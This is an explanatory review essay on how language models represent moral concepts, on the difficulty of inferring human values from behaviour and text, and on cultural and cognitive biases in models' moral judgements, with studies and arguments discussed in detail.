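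Models do much better when the rule is simple. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* describes a test in which 21 models decided whether someone deserved a good or bad reputation after helping another person or refusing to. Every model except Llama 2 7B approved of helping a person with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing to help such a person. Theorists have shown that such rules can sustain cooperation. But the models only had to judge behavior, and Rai and colleagues' results suggest that predicting when people will keep their judgments to themselves is harder.

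### Early searches for moral associations

Researchers were looking for moral content in text well before chatbots could answer survey questions. A study by Jentzsch and colleagues, summarised in *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019), turned sentences into vectors and measured how close each action was to approval or disapproval. The method rated killing living beings as bad but not killing time, and spreading information as good but not spreading misinformation, so the vectors must have captured more than the bad associations of the word "kill". At first the method worked only for simple actions, with one verb and a little context.

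Schramowski and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for a single direction from wrong to right in language models' sentence vectors. They used principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most. They concluded that this line tracked moral approval in BERT, an early Google language model. Vectors from another model had several such directions instead of one, and BERT's scores didn't correlate strongly with people's ratings of more complex actions.

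These studies showed that ordinary writing contains recoverable information about what people approve of. They couldn't show whether a model distinguishes between kinds of wrong, because a single scale from bad to good doesn't separate cruelty from disloyalty or blasphemy.

### Six moral foundations

Most researchers looking for finer distinctions take their list of moral concerns from Moral Foundations Theory. Psychologists including Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed the theory, which holds that people's moral judgments draw on several innate foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. Each has a matching kind of wrong, such as betrayal for loyalty and degradation for sanctity. The theory also predicts that the foundations form two sets, with care, fairness and liberty protecting individuals and loyalty, authority and sanctity binding people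 into groups.

Psychologists disagree about the list of moral foundations. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that all moral judgment is based on perceived harm, so someone who condemns flag-burning sees it as hurting somebody. Another theory derives seven moral domains from the benefits of cooperation. Some researchers hope models can help with this dispute. If a network trained on human writing separates the foundations, they take that as support for the view that morality has several parts.

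Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each of the six foundations on OLMo-2 1B, a small base model. Each probe learned to tell sentences about one kind of wrong from neutral sentences of the same form, such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". All six probes reached 100% accuracy at their best layer. But each was tested on only 16 sentences, and a probe with a true accuracy of about 80% could sometimes get them all right.

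The angles between the six probes are more informative. Each probe's weights define a direction in the model's activation space, so we can compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosines would be close to 1 if the model represented only that a sentence concerned morality, and close to 0 if it represented the foundations as unrelated topics. At a typical middle layer they averaged 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees.

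We can picture each direction as a mixture of a part that all six share, s, and a part of its own, uᵢ:

wᵢ = √c × s + √(1 − c) × uᵢ

If s and all the uᵢ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, the cosine between any two directions is c. A value of 0.26 then means that about a quarter of each direction's squared length comes from the shared part. The model seems to represent something common to all six kinds of wrong, and a good deal that is specific to each.

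For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes in the same way for sentiment, style, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The cosines between their directions averaged only 0.013, so they were almost at right angles. But tense and topic have no obvious connection, whereas people deplore both betrayal and cruelty. Six kinds of accident or illness might also share a direction. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that the part the moral directions share could reflect emotional charge, and didn't run the control that would rule this out.

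### Small samples and sentences written by a model

Each probe learned 2,049 numbers from its foundation's 32 training pairs, or 64 sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on random resamples of the pairs, the directions stayed fairly stable in the later layers but less so in the first six. The choice of neutral sentences also made a large difference. Comparing the non-moral examples with one shared pool of neutral sentences, instead of matching each sentence with its own neutral counterpart, raised their average cosine to 0.53, twice the figure for the moral foundations.

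Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the sentences from examples written by hand, and automatic filters removed unsuitable ones. Sentences from one model may be more alike than the moral language of novels, sermons and arguments. To check whether this affected the finding, Reblitz-Richardson calculated six new directions in a larger model from 30 short scenarios that psychologists had written and tested on people. These directions also had something in common, which supports the original finding.

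In the same check, the two directions for the same foundation, one from each set of sentences, had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. By the same method, directions for different foundations within Reblitz-Richardson's own set had an average cosine of 0.41. So "care" in that set was more like "fairness" in the same set than like "care" in the other. Five scenarios per foundation give a noisy direction, and noise lowers the cosine, so the true match is probably closer. But the directions still seem to reflect the style of the sentences as well as their moral content.

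The two groups that the theory predicts didn't appear. At the same middle layer, the average cosine was 0.265 within the groups and 0.260 between them. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory places in different groups. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both involve protecting something vulnerable.

This result doesn't refute the theory, even for this model. Six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the predicted division would rank first by chance one time in ten, and even that result would not have met the usual standard of one in twenty. The predicted division never ranked higher than fourth, so there was no sign of the grouping, but the test could have missed a small effect. The theory is also about people's minds, while the angles may depend on which wrongs writers tend to mention together.

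Reblitz-Richardson also studied 300 dilemmas that set two moral foundations against each other. In one, a nurse breaks hospital rules to relieve a dying patient's pain, which sets care against authority. About 12% of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane of its own two foundations, compared with 4% for pairs of unrelated foundations. Much of the rest may represent the conflict itself. But the dilemmas read like very short stories, while the other sentences are bare statements, and Reblitz-Richardson found that this difference in style explained why the two kinds of direction formed separate clusters.

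### How early moral concepts appear in pretraining

OLMo-2's developers saved many versions of the model during pretraining, so researchers can see when moral distinctions appear. Before training, the six directions were nearly unrelated (a cosine of 0.06) and the probes performed at chance. After 5,000 steps, the cosine peaked at 0.34 and the probes' accuracy had reached 97%. By then the model had been trained on about 10 billion tokens, roughly half a percent of its eventual total. The cosine then fell slowly to 0.29.

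Early success might mean only that the model had learned which words are bad. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 pairs of sentences for *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), each describing the same action in different circumstances. For example, someone lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him, and a man gives his last loaf of bread to either a hungry stranger or a wealthy one. Probes could detect single loaded words such as "betrayed" after about 1,000 training steps, but they could detect these subtler contrasts only after about 5,000.

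The pairs came in four types. A probe trained on three types classified the fourth with 85% accuracy in the finished model, while a classifier based only on which words were present scored 60%. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model derives moral meaning from context. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because a language model's training already teaches it that "protect", "safe" and "innocent" are pleasant words and that "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are unpleasant ones. A probe could therefore carry a rule about pleasantness from one type to another without combining any words. The simple classifier had no information that "safe" resembles "protect". The bread example is a better test, because "hungry" isn't a pleasant word.

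Explicit moral instruction made little difference to the moral probe's accuracy. Starting from the version saved at 1,000 steps, Reblitz-Richardson trained copies of the model further on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements like "Stealing is wrong", or on Darwin. The probe's accuracy was 74% or 75% in every case. After training on the repeated statements, less random noise in the activations was enough to disrupt the probe, perhaps because the model had memorised a sentence pattern. But most of that difference disappeared when the noise was scaled to the size of the activations. The experiment also used only small amounts of further training on one small model.

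### From base models to steering

In a larger study, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers used about 200 short scenarios for each of the five original foundations. They used about 200 more that broke only social conventions, because some psychologists hold that people treat a breach of manners as different in kind from a moral wrong. The set began as 130 scenarios by psychologists. A small OpenAI model added the rest, and people checked the additions.

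To find the direction for loyalty, for example, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the loyalty scenarios and subtracted the average over a contrasting set. They then measured how far the activations for Reddit posts, which people had labelled by foundation, lay along the direction. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, posts about the foundation scored higher along its direction than the comparison posts did.

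The test used real people's writing, which makes it stronger than one limited to model-written sentences. In the weakest cases the separation was slight. A post about the foundation would outscore a comparison post only a little over 55% of the time, and the researchers reported whichever layer separated the posts best. But because these were base models, the result is good evidence that pretraining can produce moral distinctions, even if the pretraining text included some chatbot output.

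Post-training changed these distinctions differently across models. It made care more distinct in the smaller Llama model and sanctity more distinct in Mistral, but made all five foundations less distinct in the smallest Qwen model. It hardly affected the largest Llama. Developers' choices therefore seem to strengthen or weaken moral distinctions that the model already had, at least at this level of detail.

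Yu and colleagues overstate how much the separate directions support theories with several moral foundations over those that reduce morality to harm. Reblitz-Richardson's probes could also distinguish tense, style and topic perfectly, so a network of this size can give almost any set of categories separate directions. In some comparisons, Yu and colleagues also subtracted the average for the other foundations, which removes whatever the foundations share, including any common concern with harm. Writers use different words for betrayal and desecration, so a model has to track the difference to predict their sentences, whatever the psychology behind them.

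The probes and the Reddit comparisons show representation. To test whether the directions affect answers, Yu and colleagues added a multiple of each direction to the model's activations while it answered a moral questionnaire:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's activation, v is the direction for a foundation, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, a positive push raised the model's score for that foundation, a negative push lowered it, and the change was nearly proportional to α. The researchers had chosen the layer that responded best in each model, which makes the result look stronger, but the effect appeared in every model family.

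They also broke the activations into many narrower features and shifted the activations along the ten that best matched each foundation. For care, the ten included separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. In 17 of 20 cases, shifting along the ten features changed the scores more than shifting along the whole direction.

This is the best evidence so far that models use moral concepts they learned in pretraining, though it shows only that the directions *can* change the answers. A model might rely on them very little without such intervention. Removing a direction and seeing which answers change would be a better test. Reblitz-Richardson tried this in a preliminary experiment, and removing a foundation's direction changed what the model wrote about that foundation. But the experiment didn't include a comparison with removing a random direction, which might have had a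 similar effect.

The effect of steering also depended on post-training. Steering of the same relative strength moved the questionnaire scores over three times as much in the post-trained version of the smaller Llama as in its base model, and twenty times as much in Mistral. In the Qwen models, post-training reduced the effect to between a quarter and a half of its size in the base models. Base models may respond weakly because they are less suited to answering questionnaires, so a small effect doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the concept.

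Steering also changed the models' answers about their politics and general values. Models steered towards the foundations that bind groups together gave more conservative answers, as people who endorse those foundations do in surveys. Some of the structure the theory predicts may therefore appear in the answers, even though Reblitz-Richardson didn't find it in the angles. But these are all answers to questionnaires, and steering that makes a model agree more strongly that loyalty matters might not affect whether it would keep a secret.

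## Inferring what people value from what they write

A model may have learned that people admire hard work and still fail to infer what a particular job candidate wants. Suppose she spends the evening before her interview practising answers. She may want the job, or she may want to please her mother in the next room. Engineers began trying to infer people's goals from their actions long before chatbots existed.

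### Goals from behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the approach in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Reinforcement learning usually starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that the observed behaviour would maximise. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as a task where this could help, because a good driver weighs speed against safety but would struggle to write down how much each counts.

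Ng and Russell assumed that the behaviour was optimal. People make mistakes, so later methods allow for random ones. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most common formula:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that someone makes choice c, E[U(c)] is how much they can expect to value the result, and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. If β is zero they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

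Suppose the candidate can either prepare or watch television each evening, and she prepares on 73% of evenings. By the formula, β times the difference in value between the two is about 1. She could make the same choices by caring slightly about preparing and choosing carefully, or by caring a great deal and choosing carelessly.

Many mistakes are systematic. If someone wants to prepare but keeps putting it off to watch television, a method that assumes mistakes are occasional and random will wrongly infer that they prefer television to preparing.

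### One choice, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem goes deeper than this. They describe a person as a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her skill and all her biases. Her behaviour, π, is the result:

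p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. Take an evening when the candidate prepares. At least three pairs of planner and goal explain it:

| Planner | Goal | Value of preparing | Value of television | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent: picks the highest value | To get the job (R) | +1 | −1 | Prepares |
| Perverse: picks the lowest value | To avoid the job (−R) | −1 | +1 | Prepares |
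| Indifferent: prepares whatever the values are | None (0) | 0 | 0 | Prepares |

An assistant would help her practise if it believed the first explanation, try to lose her invitation if it believed the second, and have no reason to do anything for her if it believed the third.

Watching her on other evenings can't settle the matter, because the perverse planner reverses her goal every time and the indifferent one can produce any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, and even then any reward function is compatible with her behaviour. Whatever the observer then does on her behalf, she might have a goal for which the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

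### Why simplicity doesn't help

The second and third explanations seem absurd, and scientists usually reject absurd explanations because simpler ones are available. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether simplicity can rule out these explanations too. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that states it.

A correct explanation of a person's behaviour pairs a planner with a goal, and running the planner on that goal reproduces the behaviour. So the explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. The indifferent explanation is hardly longer than that program, because it adds only that she would act this way whatever she wanted. Another explanation of about the same length is that her goal is to do exactly what she does, so even her lapses count as successes.

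The explanation most of us would give is probably longer. It has to specify how badly she procrastinates and how much she overrates her own charm, and her behaviour alone doesn't determine those numbers. This part of the argument is a conjecture, supported by the fact that philosophers and economists have failed to find a simple rule for separating people's wants from their errors. The proofs also assume a sensible programming language, since somebody could design one in which the right explanation was the shortest.

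Even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity can't rule out the perverse explanation. Putting a minus sign on both the correct planner and the correct goal gives an explanation that predicts the same behaviour and is barely longer. A preference for short explanations will therefore never strongly favour what someone wants over its exact opposite.

The observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose resource rationality, which assumes that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. It explains many errors as reasonable shortcuts and gives more weight to choices that someone has thought about for longer. It also rules out the possibility that someone works out the best action in order to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered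 the idea and thought it extremely hard to apply in practice. Even if it can be applied, it is still a normative assumption, so it doesn't show that observation alone would have been enough.

### What people say about wants and mistakes

The candidate might write to a friend, "I meant to prepare, but I kept putting it off, and now I could kick myself." The sentence separates her goal from her failure to pursue it, a distinction her behaviour doesn't reveal. We make a similar distinction when we blame a man differently for forgetting a birthday than for ignoring it. In an apology, the writer usually admits falling short of a standard that both people accept.

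This kind of writing can help supply the missing assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann define a reasonable explanation as one that agrees with human judgments about rationality, and novels, letters and advice columns contain an enormous number of these judgments. A model that learns to predict them can learn that readers will think the candidate wants the job. It doesn't need a short formula for human irrationality, because it can learn from millions of cases. Similarly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that we may not be able to learn enough about concepts like honesty and helpfulness from decisions alone, and that models trained on text may pick up roughly what these concepts mean.

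But writing is also behaviour, so an observer who knows everything the candidate would do also knows everything she would write, and the proof still applies. The perverse candidate, whose goal is to avoid the job, would write the same letter to her friend. We dismiss this possibility because we assume that people mostly mean what they say and have some idea of what they want. A model can learn from text that people make this assumption, but that doesn't make it true, and developers still have to decide that the system should rely on it.

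Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the same action fits two opposite goals, depending on how the person reasoned. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. If she wants money, she has judged from the cards that she will probably win. If she is attracted to Bob and hopes to flatter him by letting him win, she has judged from his confidence that he has the better hand.

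If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it used the cards or Bob's manner to estimate her chances, provided we knew what its variables stood for. With a human Alice, we might instead read what she wrote to Bob afterwards: "I really thought I had you." But she would also write that if she were flattering him.

To infer what people value from what they write, a reader needs to know how often people in their position say things they don't mean. Suppose half of all applicants are keen on the job they apply for, and every keen applicant says so in the cover letter. If 80% of the others say so too, an applicant who claims to be keen has a 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or 56%, chance of telling the truth. In letters to friends, perhaps only 10% of the others would pretend, and the same claim would be true 91% of the time. A reader can't learn the 80% figure from the cover letters alone. Other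 writing may help, such as careers advice that tells applicants to sound enthusiastic, but then someone has to judge how honest that advice is.

### Verdicts without reasons

Even sincere statements about values can be unreliable if people don't know why they hold those values. People often misreport what influenced their judgments of a stranger. Jonathan Haidt, who helped develop Moral Foundations Theory, has argued that this problem is especially common with moral judgments. In his view, people usually feel that something is wrong and then look for reasons to support that feeling.

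Haidt's best-known evidence comes from interviews he conducted with Björklund and Murphy in 2000. They told students about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first, only 20% of the students said this was all right. The interviewer answered each objection by pointing out that the story ruled out the harm in question. By the end, 32% accepted the act, and many of the rest said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

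Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that the students had good reasons but the interviewer wouldn't accept them. They asked 24 students how believable it was that the siblings' relationship wouldn't suffer, and the average answer was 25 out of 100. They then repeated the interview with 28 others. Of the 21 who disapproved, 15 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 expected the act to have bad consequences for somebody. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most of the students said they had felt under pressure or thought they had to answer as if no harm could occur.

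In a third study, only 14 of 53 students believed both that the act was harmless and that harmless acts aren't wrong. Four of those 14 had condemned it anyway. After further interviews, only one still condemned it without being able to resolve the contradiction.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues object in *Reasons or rationalizations* that people can agree with a reason without having based their judgment on it. They imagine a man who turns down a swim because getting changed is too much effort. When his friend adds that the beach will be crowded, he agrees, but the crowd had nothing to do with his decision. In their own study of 110 people, 22 said there was nothing wrong with what the siblings did, and 12 of those 22 had also endorsed one of the reasons that was supposed to explain why others condemned it.

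The researchers therefore excluded only people who had both endorsed a reason and written it down unprompted. That left 52 people, of whom eight (15%) said that the act was wrong but that they couldn't think why. Under the stricter test that Royzman and colleagues had used, only 14 people remained, and none was dumbfounded. The new test may count too many people as dumbfounded, because someone can have a reason and not think to write it down.

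So dumbfounding probably happens, though much less often than Haidt's interviews suggested. The dispute also shows that a written record can leave out reasons people had. A transcript of the interviews by Royzman and colleagues would make people appear to have no reasons, when they had several.

The verdicts were far more stable than the reasons. None of the 19 students who disapproved and heard the counterarguments changed their minds, and only eight of the 110 people in the later study did. Text is therefore probably a better guide to what people condemn than to why they condemn it. The reasons still matter because they affect how people judge new cases. People who object to incest because it damages families might accept it between siblings who grew up apart and have no family relationship, but people who think breaking the rule is wrong in itself won't.

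People may never write down reasons for some of their moral judgments. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, found moral dumbfounding, where people stand by a judgment they can't give reasons for, in China, in India and in a sample drawn mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. They suggest that people learn to treat taboo acts as wrong without ever discussing them, and so never learn any reasons. If that is right, a text-only learner would often see disgust at such acts but rarely find arguments about them.

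### What people say and what they choose

Economists have long distrusted stated preferences, which people report, and favored revealed preferences, which economists infer from people's choices. On this view, someone who says she values her health but never exercises has revealed that she values her free time more.

Two studies from 2018 differ on how closely what people say matches what they do in moral decisions. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets asked people whether they would give one mouse an electric shock to spare five others. People were twice as likely to refuse when the question was hypothetical as when they believed the shock was real, and their answers to the usual written dilemmas didn't predict what they did. Dickinson and Masclet, whom McHugh and colleagues cite in defence of such dilemmas, found that people's answers did predict how they behaved in a game played for real money.

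When people's words and choices conflict, it isn't obvious which to believe. Armstrong and Mindermann note that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail. They also describe an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for chocolate and wine, although those digits have no bearing on how much people value either one. A choice can therefore misrepresent what someone values as badly as a statement can, and deciding which is wrong requires another normative assumption.

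### Whose values the text records

A model learns from the writing of many people, but some groups write far more of it than others. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* put English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. But OBDILCI, which measures languages on the internet, counts pages instead of sites and puts English at about 20% and Chinese at 19%. The pages a developer collects matter most for training data. Common Crawl, the web archive behind many training sets, refers to the "overrepresentation of English-language content" in its data. According to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, 122 languages each had less than a thousandth of the pages in one of its 2026 crawls, though the title's figure of 1.7 billion speakers is a rough estimate.

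The language of a text is only a rough guide to its writer's values, since a Kenyan and a Texan may both write in English. Writers' age, class and period are harder to count than their language. The web is only a few decades old, so it records recent opinion much more fully than older opinion, and for most of history only a small minority of people could write. Ratings from post-training have a similar limit. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that they capture what raters preferred when developers collected them, and that they don't change when people do.

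Finished models lean towards the values of rich Western countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five GPT models with national surveys, and all five came closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models which country to answer for brought them closer to that country's answers in 71% to 81% of cases, but the lean didn't disappear. The lean also affects advice. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), three leading models answered people's personal dilemmas, and another model scored the advice on a scale where 3 was neutral. Support for personal autonomy averaged about 4.5 and attention to family about 2.8. The study lists self-help books and relationship forums as a possible cause, along with the views of raters and users, but can't separate their effects.

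Evidence from base models is mixed on whether the text is to blame. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson et al., 2026) examined summaries written by a base version of GPT-3 from 2021. The model presented Australia's gun law as a threat to liberty, and Angela Merkel's appeal for humanitarian treatment of migrants as a case for immigration control. It changed the values in United Nations documents less, perhaps because many countries had already negotiated the wording. These are striking examples from one old model, as interpreted by the researchers, and they don't show how often it distorted values this way.

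*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) followed one model through its training and measured the ratio of the variation in its survey answers to the variation in people's. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as those of the population it is imitating.

| Stage of Llama 3.1 70B | Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations | Other populations |
|---|---|---|
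| Base model | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training on example answers | 0.81 | 0.43 |

The base model showed no gap between the two groups. The gap appeared as soon as post-training began, and the model then greatly understated the disagreement within non-Western populations. So the base model evidently hadn't learned from its pretraining text that people outside the West all think alike. But its answers varied too much for both groups.

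More text from a culture may not be enough to move a model towards that culture's values. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tested a model with extra training on Arabic text and found that it came no closer to the values of Arab countries. Three Chinese models trained heavily on Chinese text also stayed firmly at the self-expression end of the scale, which is associated with the West. The study attributes these results more to the survey than to the training data, because researchers usually measure a model's values with only ten questions in English. That concern applies to the results for the GPT models too. But the training data could still be part of the cause, since the Chinese models were also trained on plenty of English and the Arabic one was built on a model that somebody else had trained.

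### Three targets for value learning

Even a model trained equally on everyone's writing would need a definition of "what people value", which can mean at least three things: what people say they value, what they choose, and what they would endorse on reflection. These can all differ. Suppose a manager says that a candidate's university shouldn't matter, but over five years she has mostly hired graduates of her own. If someone showed her the figures, she might be dismayed and change how she hires, or she might decide that the teaching there really is better.

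Text is best at showing what people think on average. Models already estimate Americans' average opinion on everyday norms more accurately than almost any individual American does, though they do worse on other societies. An average can also hide bitter disagreement, and a majority can be wrong.

Text is a poor source of evidence about what people choose. It contains some, in court cases about discrimination, for example, or in research on hiring. But writers report unusual choices more readily than ordinary ones, and a hiring manager's own files would be much better evidence than anything she has published. Even with those files, we could infer her preferences only by making the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

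For the third target, text mostly provides material for a prediction rather than the answer itself. It contains many arguments, second thoughts and accounts of people changing their minds, which a model could use to predict how the manager would react to the figures. But nobody has written down conclusions on questions that people haven't considered yet. There may also be no single conclusion to predict. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people changed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument, and others in which the order of the questions changed what people said they valued. What the manager would endorse may therefore depend on whom she talks to first. Someone has to decide what kind of reflection counts, and that decision is another normative assumption.

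Researchers often don't say which target they mean, which explains part of the dispute over whether GPT-4 changed the problem. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values. The papers relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

### The case against preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target. A preference is only a ranking of one thing above another. People construct their preferences from reasons and from richer concepts such as honesty, beauty or health, so a system that learns the ranking without the reasons has no basis for extending it to a new case. For example, a manager may prefer one job candidate because the candidate is more honest or because the candidate is cheaper to hire, and these reasons can lead to different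 choices next time.

Some values are also hard to rank against one another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them, since a slightly higher salary abroad wouldn't settle the choice. A utility function can't represent this because it gives every option a single number. They propose modelling such decisions in three steps. The person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another as far as she can, and then decides.

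An assistant has to do something, and whatever it does will favour one option, as a defender of preferences could point out. But if the assistant knew the woman had no preference, it could explain what she would give up with each choice instead of picking one for her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that suit their roles, such as what makes a good assistant, rather than people's preferences. They want the people affected to negotiate these standards. On this view, a rater who picks the better of two answers is judging what a good answer looks like, not reporting what she wants for herself. Text is a promising source for such standards because professional codes, complaints about bad doctors and guides for new managers all describe how someone in a role should behave, often with reasons. But these texts describe roles that people have held, and nobody in any profession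 has advised millions of people at once, so people haven't yet had to agree on how such an adviser should behave.

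## Whether moral judgement shares the strengths and faults of reasoning learned from text

An assistant that advises millions of people can give the same bad advice millions of times, so it would help to know where its moral judgement is likely to fail. Models learned much of their reasoning from human writing, and it has recognisable faults. If a model learns moral judgement by the same process from the same text, it should succeed and fail in similar places. That hypothesis makes four predictions:

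| What researchers found elsewhere | What to expect in moral judgement |
|---|---|
| Models do better on common tasks than on rare ones | Better judgement on familiar dilemmas |
| Wording and believable conclusions sway their logic | Verdicts that change with morally irrelevant wording |
| Their errors about everyday norms correlate | The same moral mistakes in different models |
| They neglect causes that a problem doesn't mention | Blindness to considerations that writers seldom mention |

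Confirming these predictions would only weakly support the hypothesis, since almost any learner does better on familiar problems. Evidence against it is easier to find. If models show a moral fault that people don't, or show it only after post-training, the fault is hard to attribute to the text.

### Familiar dilemmas and buried details

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with people on two sets of 12 moral stories. The first set came from published research, so the stories may have been in the models' training data. In one story, a reviewer must decide whether to criticise a company's harmful product and risk her relationship with the company. The stories in the second set were new. The researchers had removed morally loaded words from them and left in irrelevant details.

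Models and people listed the morally relevant features of each story, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would need to know. Nearly 600 people per set then compared the answers in pairs. The researchers turned these comparisons into a skill score, β, for each model or group, using the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β_B − β_A))

People's score is fixed at zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14 for spotting relevant features in the published stories, meaning a judge would prefer its answer to a person's about 53% of the time. On the new stories it scored −0.35, or about 41%. Three of the six models did worse than people at this task on the new stories, but none had on the published ones.

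The drop fits the prediction about familiar dilemmas, but the second set was both new and messier, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The judges also changed, from mostly North American to mostly British. On the new stories, the models were weak only at noticing and weighing features. They still gave reasons and drew conclusions about as well as people did.

The prediction about unmentioned considerations remains largely untested, because every story contained relevant facts and the researchers asked for them. It would be harder for a model to notice something when nobody asks. Suppose a manager wants help shortening a list of interview questions that includes whether the candidate plans to have children. The model might improve the grammar and say nothing about discrimination. To test the prediction properly, researchers would also have to measure how often each consideration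 appears in the training text.

However, when Kilov and colleagues asked what further information would matter, four of the six models beat people on the published stories, and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did so on the new ones. Models can evidently look beyond the stated facts when asked to.

### Performance and competence

A model could do well on all these stories by reproducing what people usually write about such cases. Haas and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, call this the facsimile problem. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving appropriate answers based on the considerations that matter.

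They propose writing questions that no model has seen and varying them systematically, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service. Some changes should alter the verdict and others shouldn't. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, doesn't think current systems have moral competence, but the paper only proposes a way to test this and doesn't report a result.

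*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reworded 30 published scenarios in ways that ought to matter. In one, a person who copied a classmate's answer sheet for an exam became a person who copied the classmate's notes about it. People's average rating rose from −2.24 to −1.27, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from −3.8 to −2.37. The model still rated copying notes slightly lower than people rated cheating. Part of that gap comes from its tendency to give extreme ratings, since it also rated someone who turned down a job with a weapons manufacturer more favourably than people did. This pair of scenarios alone doesn't show that the model missed the difference between them.

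### Doing nothing and saying "no"

The best evidence about irrelevant wording concerns two biases that are easy to confuse. Suppose an interviewer discovers that a colleague marks candidates down for their accents, and she asks a chatbot for advice. Her question could take several forms:

| What drives the answer | Should she report him? | Should she keep quiet? | Her report will go out tonight unless she withdraws it. Should she? |
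|---|---|---|---|
| The view that he should face a report | Yes | No | No |
| The view that he shouldn't | No | Yes | Yes |
| A preference for doing nothing | No | Yes | No |
| A habit of answering "no" | No | No | No |

A preference for doing nothing is called omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. People have this bias too, with a large average effect of 0.80 standard deviations across the 21 samples Yeung combined in *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*.

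In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 for both biases. They first compared the models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral, such as whether to blow the whistle at work, and nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. A second study, with 474 people, varied the wording, and a third, with 491, used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

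The models had a stronger omission bias than people did. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose to help others about half the time, whether or not helping required them to act. The models chose to help about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were. On the Reddit dilemmas, switching between "yes" and "no" wordings of the same question shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

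Models could have learned omission bias from people's writing, although that wouldn't explain why they have more of it than people do. They are unlikely to have learned the habit of answering "no" by imitating people's judgments, because people barely show it.

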